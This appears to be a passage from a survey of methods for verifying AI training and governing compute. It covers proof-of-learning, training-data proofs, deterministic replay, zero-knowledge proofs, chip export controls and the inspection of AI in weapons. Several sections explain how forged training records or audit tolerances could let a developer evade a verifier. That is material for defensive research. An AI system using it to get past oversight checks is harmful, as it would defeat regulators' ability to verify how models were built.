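AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* doubted that a limit on Ethereum mining in the driver would last, because miners could unlock every card by altering one driver. Nvidia replied that the driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit on some machines. It restored the limit in a later version, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. Miners also found ways around the limit. The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using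 mining.

The limiter restricted one use of a GPU that customers already owned. But Ethereum mining was unusually easy to target. Every miner had to run the same published algorithm, because changing it would produce worthless results. Developers can write AI training programs in many different ways, and the same operations appear in scientific work. A limiter for training would have to recognise a much less distinctive workload, which users could disguise.

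### Processors with features for sale

Intel used a different kind of lock, which customers could pay to remove. In 2010 it sold a Pentium processor whose owners could pay $50 to unlock extra memory and a faster way of handling several tasks, according to TechPowerUp. In November 2022 it extended the idea to its Xeon server processors under the name Intel On Demand. SGX was one of the locked features, according to PC Perspective's *Software Defined Silicon Rides Again, Meet Intel On Demand* (2022), so some customers would have to buy a licence to use an enclave.

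Box, an Intel engineer, described how a customer activates a processor feature. The customer first loads a certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then a token for the feature. The processor checks the token against the certificate and turns the feature on. It can also produce a statement of which features are active. Customers could pay once or according to use.

On Demand was much less restrictive than the operating licences proposed for AI chips. The processor worked without any licence, and a feature bought outright stayed on. A regulator would instead want a chip that loses most of its performance when its licence expires, which requires a clock or counter that the owner cannot tamper with.

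Intel argued that customers should not have to pay for features they might never use. One of its engineers told HPCwire that buyers often did not know on the first day whether their software would need those features (*Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash*, 2023). But many buyers felt they were paying twice for hardware they already owned. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* pointed out that the later Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand. Intel archived the supporting software on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* took this as a sign that Intel had abandoned the scheme and said it was unclear whether On Demand had ever caught on.

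## Proof-of-learning, 2021–2022

Confidential computing lets a customer check a GPU's firmware and settings, but not how a developer trained a particular model. In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh left verifying training as an open problem. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed a method that needed no special hardware. The developer keeps a log of the training run, which someone else can test by repeating parts of the run.

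### Settling who trained a model

Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with model theft, not government oversight. Training a model is expensive but copying its weights costs almost nothing, so a thief could publish a stolen model and claim to have made it. The real developer would then have to convince a court otherwise. Developers could already watermark a model by giving it a hidden response to certain unusual inputs, but they had to alter the training to do so, and thieves could sometimes remove the watermark. Jia and colleagues wanted to use evidence that ordinary training already produces.

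Proof-of-learning was also proposed for model owners who spread training over other people's computers. A faulty or malicious worker could send back wrong weights, so the owner would want to check them before using them.

In both cases a prover makes a claim about a computation and a verifier checks it. The name "proof-of-learning" follows "proof-of-work", in which a computer proves it has done work by solving an otherwise useless puzzle, as in Bitcoin mining. Training needs no such puzzle because it already takes a lot of computation.

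For this purpose, a record was secure enough if forging it took at least as much computation as training the model honestly, because a thief would then gain nothing by stealing. A developer with something to hide from a regulator is harder to guard against, because it holds the real records and may be willing to use more computation on a false record than it used to train the model. The 2021 paper does not address this kind of opponent. It also does not cite the 2020 report on verifiable claims, although both cite *SafetyNets*.

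### What the developer saves

Each training step moves every weight in the direction that reduces the model's error on a small batch of data:

*new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient*

The gradient measures how quickly the error grows as the weight increases, and the learning rate is a setting that controls how much the weight changes.

A toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each training step changes the weight to *w* − 0.2 × input × (*w* × input − correct answer). The weight starts at 1. The first training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so the weight moves to 1 − 0.2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = 2.6. The second has input 1 and correct answer 1, so the weight moves to 2.6 − 0.2 × 1 × (2.6 − 1) = 2.28. In the opposite order, the same two examples give a final weight of 2.6. Repeating the calculation therefore requires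 the starting weight, the data, the order of the data and the settings.

Jia and colleagues accordingly defined a proof as four ordered records, each with a place for every training step:

- **Weights:** a checkpoint at regular intervals, with blanks in between.
- **Data indices:** a list of which training examples went into each batch.
- **Data signatures:** a fingerprint of each batch's contents, so that the prover cannot substitute other data later.
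- **Auxiliary settings:** the learning rate, the model's architecture, and the other choices needed to repeat a step.

The prover encrypts the four records so that only the verifier can read them, signs the result, and publishes it with a timestamp. The encryption stops a thief from copying the proof, and the timestamp shows who had a proof first. The prover can keep the training data private until there is a dispute, because the signatures commit the prover to that data.

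### What the verifier replays

1. The verifier confirms the prover's signature and decrypts the records.
2. It tests the starting weights. If the prover claims to have started from random numbers, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the weights have the claimed distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few extra steps and present the stolen weights as a lucky start.
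3. For each epoch, meaning one full pass through the training data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and ranks the moves by size.
4. It loads the checkpoint before the largest move, obtains the data for that stretch, and checks the data against the signatures.
5. It repeats the training steps and compares its result with the next saved checkpoint. If the two are too far apart, it rejects the proof. If they are close enough, it goes on to the next largest move until it has used up its budget for that epoch.

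The verifier checks the largest steps because honest training usually proceeds in small ones, while a forger's shortcut tends to leave a jump. Jia and colleagues tested this by joining records from two separate runs. The jump at the join was much larger than any honest step, so the verifier would have found it by checking only the largest step in each epoch. Checking the same number of steps at random would have found it once in 390 tries. They also recognised that a predictable rule has weaknesses and suggested adding some random checks.

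The verifier judges how close two sets of weights are by treating each set as the coordinates of a point and measuring the distance between the points. Suppose a model has two weights. The prover saved (0.50, −1.20) and the verifier's replay gives (0.52, −1.21). The distance is the square root of 0.02² + 0.01², or about 0.022. A model that someone else trained independently might have weights (−0.30, 0.90), which is about 2.25 from the prover's, so the replay error is about 1 per cent of that distance. The verifier sets its tolerance high enough to accept every honest replay but far below the distance to an unrelated model.

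### The experiments

Jia and colleagues trained two image-recognition models, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a harder collection. Each collection has 50,000 training pictures, and each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. The largest errors for ResNet-20, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two unrelated models, were as follows:

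| What the verifier repeated | Error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from saved weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run, with settings meant to remove randomness | 0.569 |
| The whole run, with ordinary settings | 0.955 |

A verifier who repeated the run from start to finish would get a model almost as different from the original as one trained independently. Checking short stretches avoids this because each replay starts from the prover's saved weights, so errors don't have time to build up. The settings meant to remove randomness slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help with ResNet-50.

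The test of the starting weights could detect even slight prior training. It detected training in ResNet-20 after an average of seven steps and in ResNet-50 after one. After seven steps, ResNet-20 classified 10.5 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Jia and colleagues stressed that their method needed no extra storage, because developers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway and the replay error was still acceptable at that interval. But checking then takes much more computation. With one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch is a single stretch, so a verifier who replays the largest stretch in every epoch replays the whole run. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for checking but takes more storage. The figures below are for replaying one stretch per epoch with ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, at four bytes per weight.

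| Interval between checkpoints | Number saved | Storage | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |
| 39 steps | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 1 step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |

Spot checks also reveal much of the training data to the verifier. Each epoch uses the same pictures in a new order, so a verifier who replays a tenth of every epoch for 200 epochs will see practically all of them. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier who replays only one step per epoch would still see about 40 per cent.

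### Spot checks on a larger run

As an illustrative example, suppose a training run takes 100,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000. That makes 100 segments. A verifier who replays five of them, chosen at random, does 5 per cent of the work of training. If ten of the segments are false, the chance of missing all ten is

*90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58*

so the verifier catches the prover about 42 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 25 replays, a quarter of the cost of training. If only one segment is false, five replays find it just 5 per cent of the time.

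Whether those odds are good enough depends on the penalty. A company that would lose its business if caught might not risk 42 per cent, but a government that thinks the secret run could decide a war might accept much worse odds.

The storage needed depends on the size of the model. A hundred checkpoints of 100 megabytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. For a model with 175 billion weights at two bytes each, one checkpoint is 350 gigabytes and a hundred take up 35 terabytes. A large developer can afford that much storage, but it is harder to send the files to a verifier and to persuade the developer to share something so valuable. Many training methods also keep running averages for each weight. The verifier would need these for an accurate replay, and saving them makes every checkpoint larger.

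### Why two honest runs differ

The verifier needs a tolerance because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round numbers, and the effect of rounding depends on the order of the operations. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

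A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of small tasks that run at the same time. *Verde* (2025), a paper on verifying machine-learning programs, explains that the way a GPU divides the work depends on its number of cores and amount of memory, even when every chip follows the same arithmetic standard. This can change the output users see. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, can rank a different prediction first on different types of processor despite starting from the same random seed.

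Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues showed that if every step adds independent noise, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. They treated this partly as an advantage, because a thief could not realistically reproduce the developer's exact path by accident.

But a tolerance also helps forgers. A false checkpoint only has to be close enough to the result of honest training that the verifier would blame the difference on the chip.

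### An assumption that failed

The scheme's security depended on the assumption that a false record takes at least as much computation to make as a true one. A thief who has only the final weights could try to work backwards to a plausible starting point, but each backward step takes at least as much computation as a training step. When Jia and colleagues tried to save effort by taking larger backward steps, the resulting records failed the check. They could not rule out a method that needs less computation, so they stated the claim about working backwards as a conjecture. The security of hash functions also depends on unproved assumptions, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to break those.

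A few months later, in August 2021, Zhang and others challenged this assumption by reporting ways to make an acceptable false record with less computation than training required. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a paper from the original authors' group, that those attacks depended on settings a verifier could avoid, but that attacks requiring less computation defeated the published scheme more generally.

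The scheme held up better when Fang and colleagues tried, and failed, to construct a second, genuine training run that ended at the stolen weights. Independent runs with the same design and data finished far apart, and neither reordering the data nor inventing new data made a run end at those weights. The researchers did not regard this as proof that constructing such a run is impossible.

They concluded that nobody could yet prove a scheme of this kind secure. Such a proof would require a theory of training noise good enough to separate honest rounding from tampering, and a way of choosing which steps to replay that always includes a false one if any exist. It would also have to show that knowing the final weights does not reduce the computation needed to produce a false record, which is an open problem in the theory of machine learning. Until such a proof was possible, they recommended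 relying more on cryptography, for example by making the prover commit to all the training data before the verifier chooses what to check.

### Proofs of training data

Policy writers took up the idea despite these weaknesses. In March 2023, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposed a public trust that would license data to AI developers, and cited Jia and colleagues for a way to check that a developer had used no other data. That same month, Shavit adopted the training transcript for inspections under a treaty, and then worked on making it harder to fake.

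Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, changed the question from who trained a model to what data the developer used. They also assumed a much stronger opponent, a developer willing to spend more on a false transcript than on the original training run. The transcript therefore has to be faithful (the listed data would produce the listed checkpoints) and unique (the developer cannot find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights).

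To ensure uniqueness, the scheme takes the random choices away from the developer. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, adds a number of its own, and hashes the resulting list to get a seed. A public formula turns that seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document later would change the seed, and with it the starting weights and data order, so a developer cannot pick a convenient starting point and then invent data to fit. The developer's number allows repeat experiments with the same data, but it is only 32 bits long, which limits how many seeds the developer can try.

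The test for faithfulness used a side effect of training. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For example, a model's average error on unseen text might be 3.20, while its error on documents from the seventh segment might be 3.19 at the checkpoint before that segment and 3.05 at the checkpoint after it. The advantage jumps from 0.01 to 0.15, as expected if the developer used those documents at that point. If the developer made up the checkpoint or skipped most of the documents, the jump is missing or too small.

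Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models, the largest of which had a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. Checking 1 per cent of the data in each segment was usually enough. They estimated that the new tests needed 1.3 per cent as much computation as training, so a verifier could run them on every segment and replay only the suspicious ones.

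The tests caught every practical attack published up to then, but a verifier can only use them to check whether a model has memorized documents on the developer's list, not ones the developer left off. Finding undisclosed data still requires a replay. In the experiments, a replay revealed an extra 5 per cent of computer code in one segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so could not detect copyright violations or an inserted backdoor. They described the methods as an opening proposal with no guarantee of security.

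The seed also has to come from a dataset that exists before training starts. That excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material. This was a minor gap in 2023, but reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training leading language models.

The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the run. For a model trained on a rare or very expensive system, Choi and colleagues suggested that the developer could rerun the disputed segment and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a shorter segment from those checkpoints, and the two would repeat the process until the segment was small enough for the verifier to check.

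### Removing the hardware differences

If two chips gave exactly the same answer, the verifier would need no tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get identical answers for small models. Boneh had also co-written the Slalom paper on checking an untrusted GPU. The 2024 paper is about customers who pay a company to train a model and want an auditor to check the work, not about regulators.

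The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer. Differences between chips appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the true value is near a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer and the auditor both round to one decimal place, and the trainer's GPU gets 2.4501 while the auditor's gets 2.4499, the results become 2.5 and 2.4. The difference grows from 0.0002 to 0.1.

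The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way unless the trainer's value was already very close to a rounded one. In that case, the trainer marks the value in the log for normal rounding, because copying the direction could produce a different result. For example, if the trainer's GPU computes 2.5001 and rounds down to 2.5, but the auditor's computes 2.4999, rounding down would give the auditor 2.4.

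Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and adapted GPT-2 (117 million) on three types of Nvidia GPU. With the rounding log, every pair of GPUs produced identical weights throughout the run.

Identical weights have identical hashes, so the two sides no longer need to exchange checkpoints to check whether they agree. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run. If those match, the disagreement started in the second half, and if not, in the first. By continuing to halve the range, they can find the segment where their runs diverge in about seven comparisons for a run with 100 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only that segment. Jia and colleagues had considered using hashes in 2021 but rejected them because even the smallest rounding difference changes a hash completely.

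With this method, training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor's run took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with the 2.78 gigabytes needed to save the model's weights, which is more than 140 times as much. That comparison assumes that the older scheme saves the weights at every step. If it saved them every 1,000 steps, it would average less than 3 megabytes per step, which is smaller than the log. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary.

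In this design the auditor repeats the whole training run, which would be far too expensive for a government checking many developers. A verifier could perhaps combine the rounding log with spot checks. That would remove the tolerance that forgers exploit, but the developer would have to save full checkpoints as well as the log, and the verifier could still miss a false segment it did not replay. Srivastava and colleagues had not yet adapted the method to training spread across many chips, which is how developers train all large models.

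Others have tried to fix the arithmetic itself. *Verde* includes a library of common operations that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. It got identical results on two processor designs, though only for running models, not training them. *Hawkeye* (2026) tries to reproduce a GPU's irregularities instead of eliminating them.

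### Proofs without a replay

A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a calculation was correct, which a verifier can check without repeating the calculation or seeing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that it had followed the agreed training procedure while keeping its data and weights private. The check would need no error tolerance, and its security would rest on standard cryptography instead of a conjecture about training.

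The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023) and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) both worked with networks of about 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 13 billion weights by proving something much easier.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
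|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 8 layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step | VGG-11 (simplified), 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | The main calculations in a test of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The same | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

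The first two systems' times differ by a factor of about 900, but they are not directly comparable because the systems used different kinds of network and different batch sizes. At 15 minutes per step, a run of 78,000 steps like those of Jia and colleagues would take more than two years to prove. Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with an earlier version of the VGG-11 proof, which took 22 minutes per step. Training and auditing the same step with their rounding log took 6 seconds.

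In response, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the finished model is to the best possible one, so the developer does not have to prove every step. This is hard to apply to deep neural networks because training can produce many different solutions, as the independent runs of Fang and colleagues illustrate.

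Liang and colleagues call proving the full training of a large language model prohibitively expensive, so their proof does not cover training. The developer first commits to a set of weights in a form that hides them and prevents later changes. Only after that does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The times in the table cover only the main operations, not a complete proof, and apply to texts of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

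This could help an auditor test a secret model for dangerous abilities, a use also proposed for secure enclaves. But the score depends only on the finished weights, so a developer that had trained on forbidden data, or used ten times the permitted compute, could produce an equally valid proof.

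## Writing on compute as a policy tool, 2018–2022

A government can try to limit the compute behind a model by controlling who gets the chips, instead of waiting for the finished model and asking for a proof. Between 2018 and 2022 several writers explained why that might be practical, and in October 2022 the United States tried it. Most of these writers wanted governments to restrict chip sales or track who was using how much compute, and very few considered changing the chips themselves.

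### Hardware as a point of control

Tim Hwang, who had attended the 2017 Oxford workshop, published a long paper on chips, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a month after the report on malicious uses came out. Hwang objected that most accounts of AI treated computing power only as a quantity. A 2016 White House report, for example, listed more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress but hardly mentioned them again. Hwang thought it also mattered what kind of chips people used, where they were made and who owned them.

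Hwang also argued that computing power can partly replace data. A program that practises in a simulation, or plays against itself, needs more calculation but fewer real examples. A maker of farm machinery with decades of records has an advantage in building farm robots, unless a technology company has enough chips to simulate the machinery. Hwang expected that as such methods spread, chips would matter more and the large companies that already had them would benefit.

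Hwang concluded that hardware is more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor, and harder to hide from regulators. Companies and institutes were then writing ethical principles for AI, but Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people could use the technology. Governments could instead apply export controls and trade policy to chips. They could also subsidise domestic production, as the United States had done through the Sematech consortium, or set standards that favoured particular chip designs for running AI in products.

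Hwang's suggestion about standards comes closest to an on-chip mechanism, but the conclusion names no feature that would report or restrict what a chip does. Its main proposals concern supply. Hwang also noted that specialised chips are hard to alter after deployment, which would be a problem for any rule built into their circuits.

### Who can make the chips

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown, developed the supply argument in much more detail. Their work had an immediate audience in the US Department of Commerce, because a 2018 law had told the department to consider export controls on emerging technologies. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* noted that AI was among the technologies the department was considering.

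Carrick Flynn, another participant in the Oxford workshop, wrote those recommendations. Flynn (2020) is about controlling supply. Flynn saw substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but treated export controls as a complicated tool that could backfire. One danger was import substitution, in which a country that cannot buy a product learns to make it. The United States and its allies would then lose the supply-chain advantage that had made the control possible.

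Two months later, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) why access to the newest chips mattered so much. A country without them can still do the calculations on older or general-purpose chips, but the same work can cost tens to thousands of times more. A project that costs $5 million on the best chips would cost $50 million at ten times the price, which a government would pay without much trouble, but $5 billion at a thousand times. An export control can therefore hinder AI development without making it impossible, and how much it does so depends on where in that range a project falls.

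Khan and Mann also pointed out that the supply chains for the most advanced AI chips were concentrated in the United States and a few allied democracies, which they saw as an opportunity for export controls. CSET described the aim as keeping China reliant on those countries for state-of-the-art chips while Beijing invested heavily in its own industry. Khan continued the supply-chain work in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021).

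The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on the subject, took a similar position. According to the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady, it recommended export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, especially in chipmaking equipment. In its final report of March 2021, the commission again called for controls on that equipment. Such controls affect who can build an advanced chip factory, without adding anything to the chips themselves.

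### Looking for AI inside a weapon

A supply rule has little effect on chips a country already owns and cannot show how the country uses them. Matthew Mittelsteadt addressed that problem for weapons in *AI Verification*, which CSET published in February 2021. The paper defines AI verification as determining whether countries' AI and AI systems comply with treaty obligations. It does not use the computer science meaning, which is checking that software behaves as expected.

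The brief addresses only whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and, if so, which of its functions the AI could control. A treaty might, for instance, allow AI to navigate a drone but require a person to decide when to fire.

Mittelsteadt expected that any inspection could be cheated. The brief uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought verification was good enough if it caught a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. A weaker check could still help by leaving potential cheaters unsure whether they would be caught.

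Earlier writers had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's software, since an AI program could be hidden in any part they had not seen. No military would agree to that, and much of the code would be unintelligible anyway. Mittelsteadt took this pessimistic account of the problem directly from the previous decade's arms-control work, citing Mark Gubrud's 2014 article on verifying a ban. Mittelsteadt did not take up the sealed weapon records of 2013, which the same article defends.

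#### Open and closed parts

Mittelsteadt's main idea was that inspectors need to see only a few of a drone's subsystems.

1. The states agree which decision must stay with a person, here the decision to fire, and which subsystems carry it out.
2. The drone's owner opens those subsystems to inspectors. Mittelsteadt called them the "verification zone".
3. Everything else, including the operating system and the fuel management, can stay closed in "quarantine zones". The inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI.
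4. The inspectors examine the weapon-release subsystem for AI and trace where its instructions come from.
5. If an instruction to fire could come from a closed part, the drone fails. If it could come only from an open part that leads back to a human operator, the drone passes.

Assuming the worst about the closed parts saves inspectors much work, because they no longer have to find hidden AI. The owner has to show that hidden AI could not reach the trigger.

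The owner could leave the zones physically unconnected, but most weapons need some communication between their parts. Mittelsteadt therefore proposed a checkpoint, a small program through which every instruction to the open zone must pass. It would check who sent the instruction and block unauthorized senders. Inspectors could concentrate on this one program, which might be short enough to understand. A more permissive version, the "centaur checkpoint", could let a navigation AI send target coordinates but stop it from sending the command to fire.

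A pass would be strong evidence that no hidden program in that drone could fire its weapon on the day of the inspection, provided the inspectors had found every connection. It would be much weaker evidence of human control, because with a centaur checkpoint the AI could still choose every target. Inspectors also couldn't conclude much about the rest of the fleet from one drone unless they picked it themselves and the others had the same design.

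Mittelsteadt accepted that existing weapons were probably too interconnected for this to work. Sending every instruction through one point might slow a weapon down, and showing its code to foreigners would help anyone who wanted to hack it. He expected states to make the changes gradually as they designed new weapons, and compared this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States was still completing its disarmament in 2021.

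#### Looking for the chip

States that refused to show any software could let inspectors look for AI chips instead. An inspector would open the weapon-release subsystem, check it for an AI chip, and confirm that the subsystem was not connected to chips elsewhere in the drone. Inspecting hardware reveals fewer secrets than reading code, so a state might even permit a search of the whole drone.

The method relies on AI chips differing from ordinary processors. AI chips do many calculations in parallel, often at lower precision, keep memory close to the processor, and have special circuits for multiplying matrices. Mittelsteadt drew partly on Khan and Mann for this, and cited a McKinsey estimate that 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would soon be designed only for AI.

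Finding such a chip would show that the subsystem could run AI, though not that it did. Finding none would prove less, because an ordinary processor can also run AI more slowly, and that speed could be enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt thought a large autonomous weapon would need the faster chips to react in time, and that a military spending millions of dollars on the weapon would not try to save money on its processor. The brief recommended the method only as a first pass, to decide which systems to inspect more closely.

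The inspector here treats the chip's presence as evidence, so the chip does not have to record or sign anything. The chips in question run finished models inside weapons, unlike the data-centre chips that train those models.

#### Noticing changes after the inspectors leave

An owner could load new software an hour after passing an inspection, so Mittelsteadt considered three ways to detect changes.

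In the most practical method, inspectors would keep a hash of the code in the drone's open zone, or of all the drone's code, and compare it with a new hash at the next visit, without keeping a copy of the code. Mittelsteadt also imagined a device on the drone that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result.

Matching hashes would show that the hashed code had not changed, but not that the drone actually ran it. An owner could store the approved program for the device to hash and run another one. Measured boot with a TPM addresses this problem, but Mittelsteadt's brief does not explain how its hashing device would. The only weakness the brief discusses is that somebody might break the hash function, which Mittelsteadt rightly considers very unlikely. Hashes also cannot distinguish a harmless security update from a new autonomous mode, so every update would require another inspection.

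A second option was to scramble the code so that it still worked but nobody could understand it. Inspectors could then keep a full copy and compare it with the drone's software later. Mittelsteadt thought this less secure than hashing, because anyone who ran the copy could learn what the weapon can do, even if not how it does it. The US defence research agency DARPA estimated that the best scrambling methods of the time could be undone with about a day's work.

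The most unusual proposal used Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic signals that a computer gives off as it works. After an inspection, a sensor on the drone would learn the patterns that the approved software produced. If it later detected an unfamiliar pattern, it would alert the inspectors, who would return. The signals are too jumbled to show which algorithm is running. Mittelsteadt considered this an advantage because the sensor could detect a change without revealing military secrets.

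Mittelsteadt cited DARPA-funded research that had detected malicious software in this way more than 99 per cent of the time, and inferred that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". That inference is too strong, because the research did not look for AI in weapons, and Mittelsteadt warns in the same brief that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers can change the signals. A high detection rate also does not show how common false alarms are. Suppose 10 drones in a fleet of 1,000 have altered software, and the sensors flag 99 per cent of those but also 2 per cent of the others. They would raise about 10 correct alarms and 20 false ones. That might be acceptable if an alarm only led to another inspection, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

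Mittelsteadt's proposed sensor and hashing device would be attached to the weapon, and the checkpoint would be part of the weapon's design. The proposals do not include a feature inside an AI chip, a limit on chip supply, or any monitoring of data centres. The brief thanks Miles Brundage, who had led both the 2018 and 2020 reports, for comments, but its endnotes do not cite either report.

### Counting compute from published papers

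In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed a much milder kind of oversight in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that governments kept being surprised by AI because they did not measure it. They wanted officials to test products on the market for faults such as bias and to follow research through publications and benchmark scores.

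Compute was one of many things that governments could track. Officials could estimate from research papers how much computing power each result had taken. They could then see which groups were able to run large experiments, and raise research grants if the cost of the leading work rose tenfold or a hundredfold. One suggested pilot project would track which organisations controlled the main inputs to AI, including computing resources and the means of producing them, to help governments decide whom to regulate.

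The number of chips and the length of the run give only an upper limit on training compute, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the limit is 1.7 × 10²³ operations and the chips did useful work 30 per cent of the time, the true figure is about 5 × 10²². An official who didn't know that percentage could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The model's size is also an unreliable guide to training compute. By one estimate, the Chinese language model PanGu-α had more weights than OpenAI's GPT-3 but took less than a sixth of the compute to train.

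Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, governments would monitor what was commercially available, not data centres, and would seek no more access to companies' information than an ordinary customer has. Officials would therefore learn nothing about a laboratory's compute if it did not publish anything about its training runs. The 2020 report on verifiable claims had at least suggested that auditors handle sensitive compute figures in private. Whittlestone and Clark proposed no chip features, and they cited the report on malicious uses for the general point that AI would raise more serious problems over time, not for its pages on hardware.

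### Heim's case for compute governance

Two months later, Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, combined the arguments about physical hardware and supply under the name "compute governance". *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim's four-part series of online posts, compared compute with other inputs to AI development, such as talent, ideas and data. The part on governance, published on 14 October 2021, gave reasons for governing compute that Heim repeated with Sastry and colleagues in 2024: the space that large computers take up, their demand for electricity, and their concentrated supply chain (Heim 2021). Heim credited these points to earlier work by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. CSET's work influenced the series through both citation and personal contact. Heim referred readers to Khan for the supply chain, and Ashwin Acharya, a CSET researcher, was one of Heim's mentors on the project.

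Heim added that a few cloud companies owned much of the hardware, and that customers could rent Google's TPUs but not buy them. People in AI governance also seemed to agree that they wanted to restrict less cautious developers' access to compute, but they had not agreed on how. Heim wrote in a footnote that he thought it fairly likely that governments would tighten export rules for AI hardware and might legally classify it as a weapon in the coming decades.

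The main proposal is to control access to chips, through supply or through the companies that rent them out. On-chip mechanisms appear only in the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, in a list of research questions that Heim described as nothing close to a research agenda. The questions include whether anyone can turn off hardware remotely, whether a chip could include a mechanism to destroy itself, and whether somebody could use security flaws in processors to take over other people's compute or make it unusable. Heim does not answer them in the posts, but they show that a leading writer on compute governance was thinking about remote switches in 2021, well before anyone published a design for one on AI chips.

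Another question in the appendix was whether someone who stole the plans for a new kind of computer could build it. If so, controlling exports would not be enough. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) warned that governments competing over very advanced AI would probably try to hack its developers, their suppliers, and anyone else with strategically important information. By that reasoning, chip companies are obvious targets. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Heim argued for making such organisations harder to break into, which protects the supply chain from thieves but does not restrict what a chip's owner can do.

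### Objections and replies

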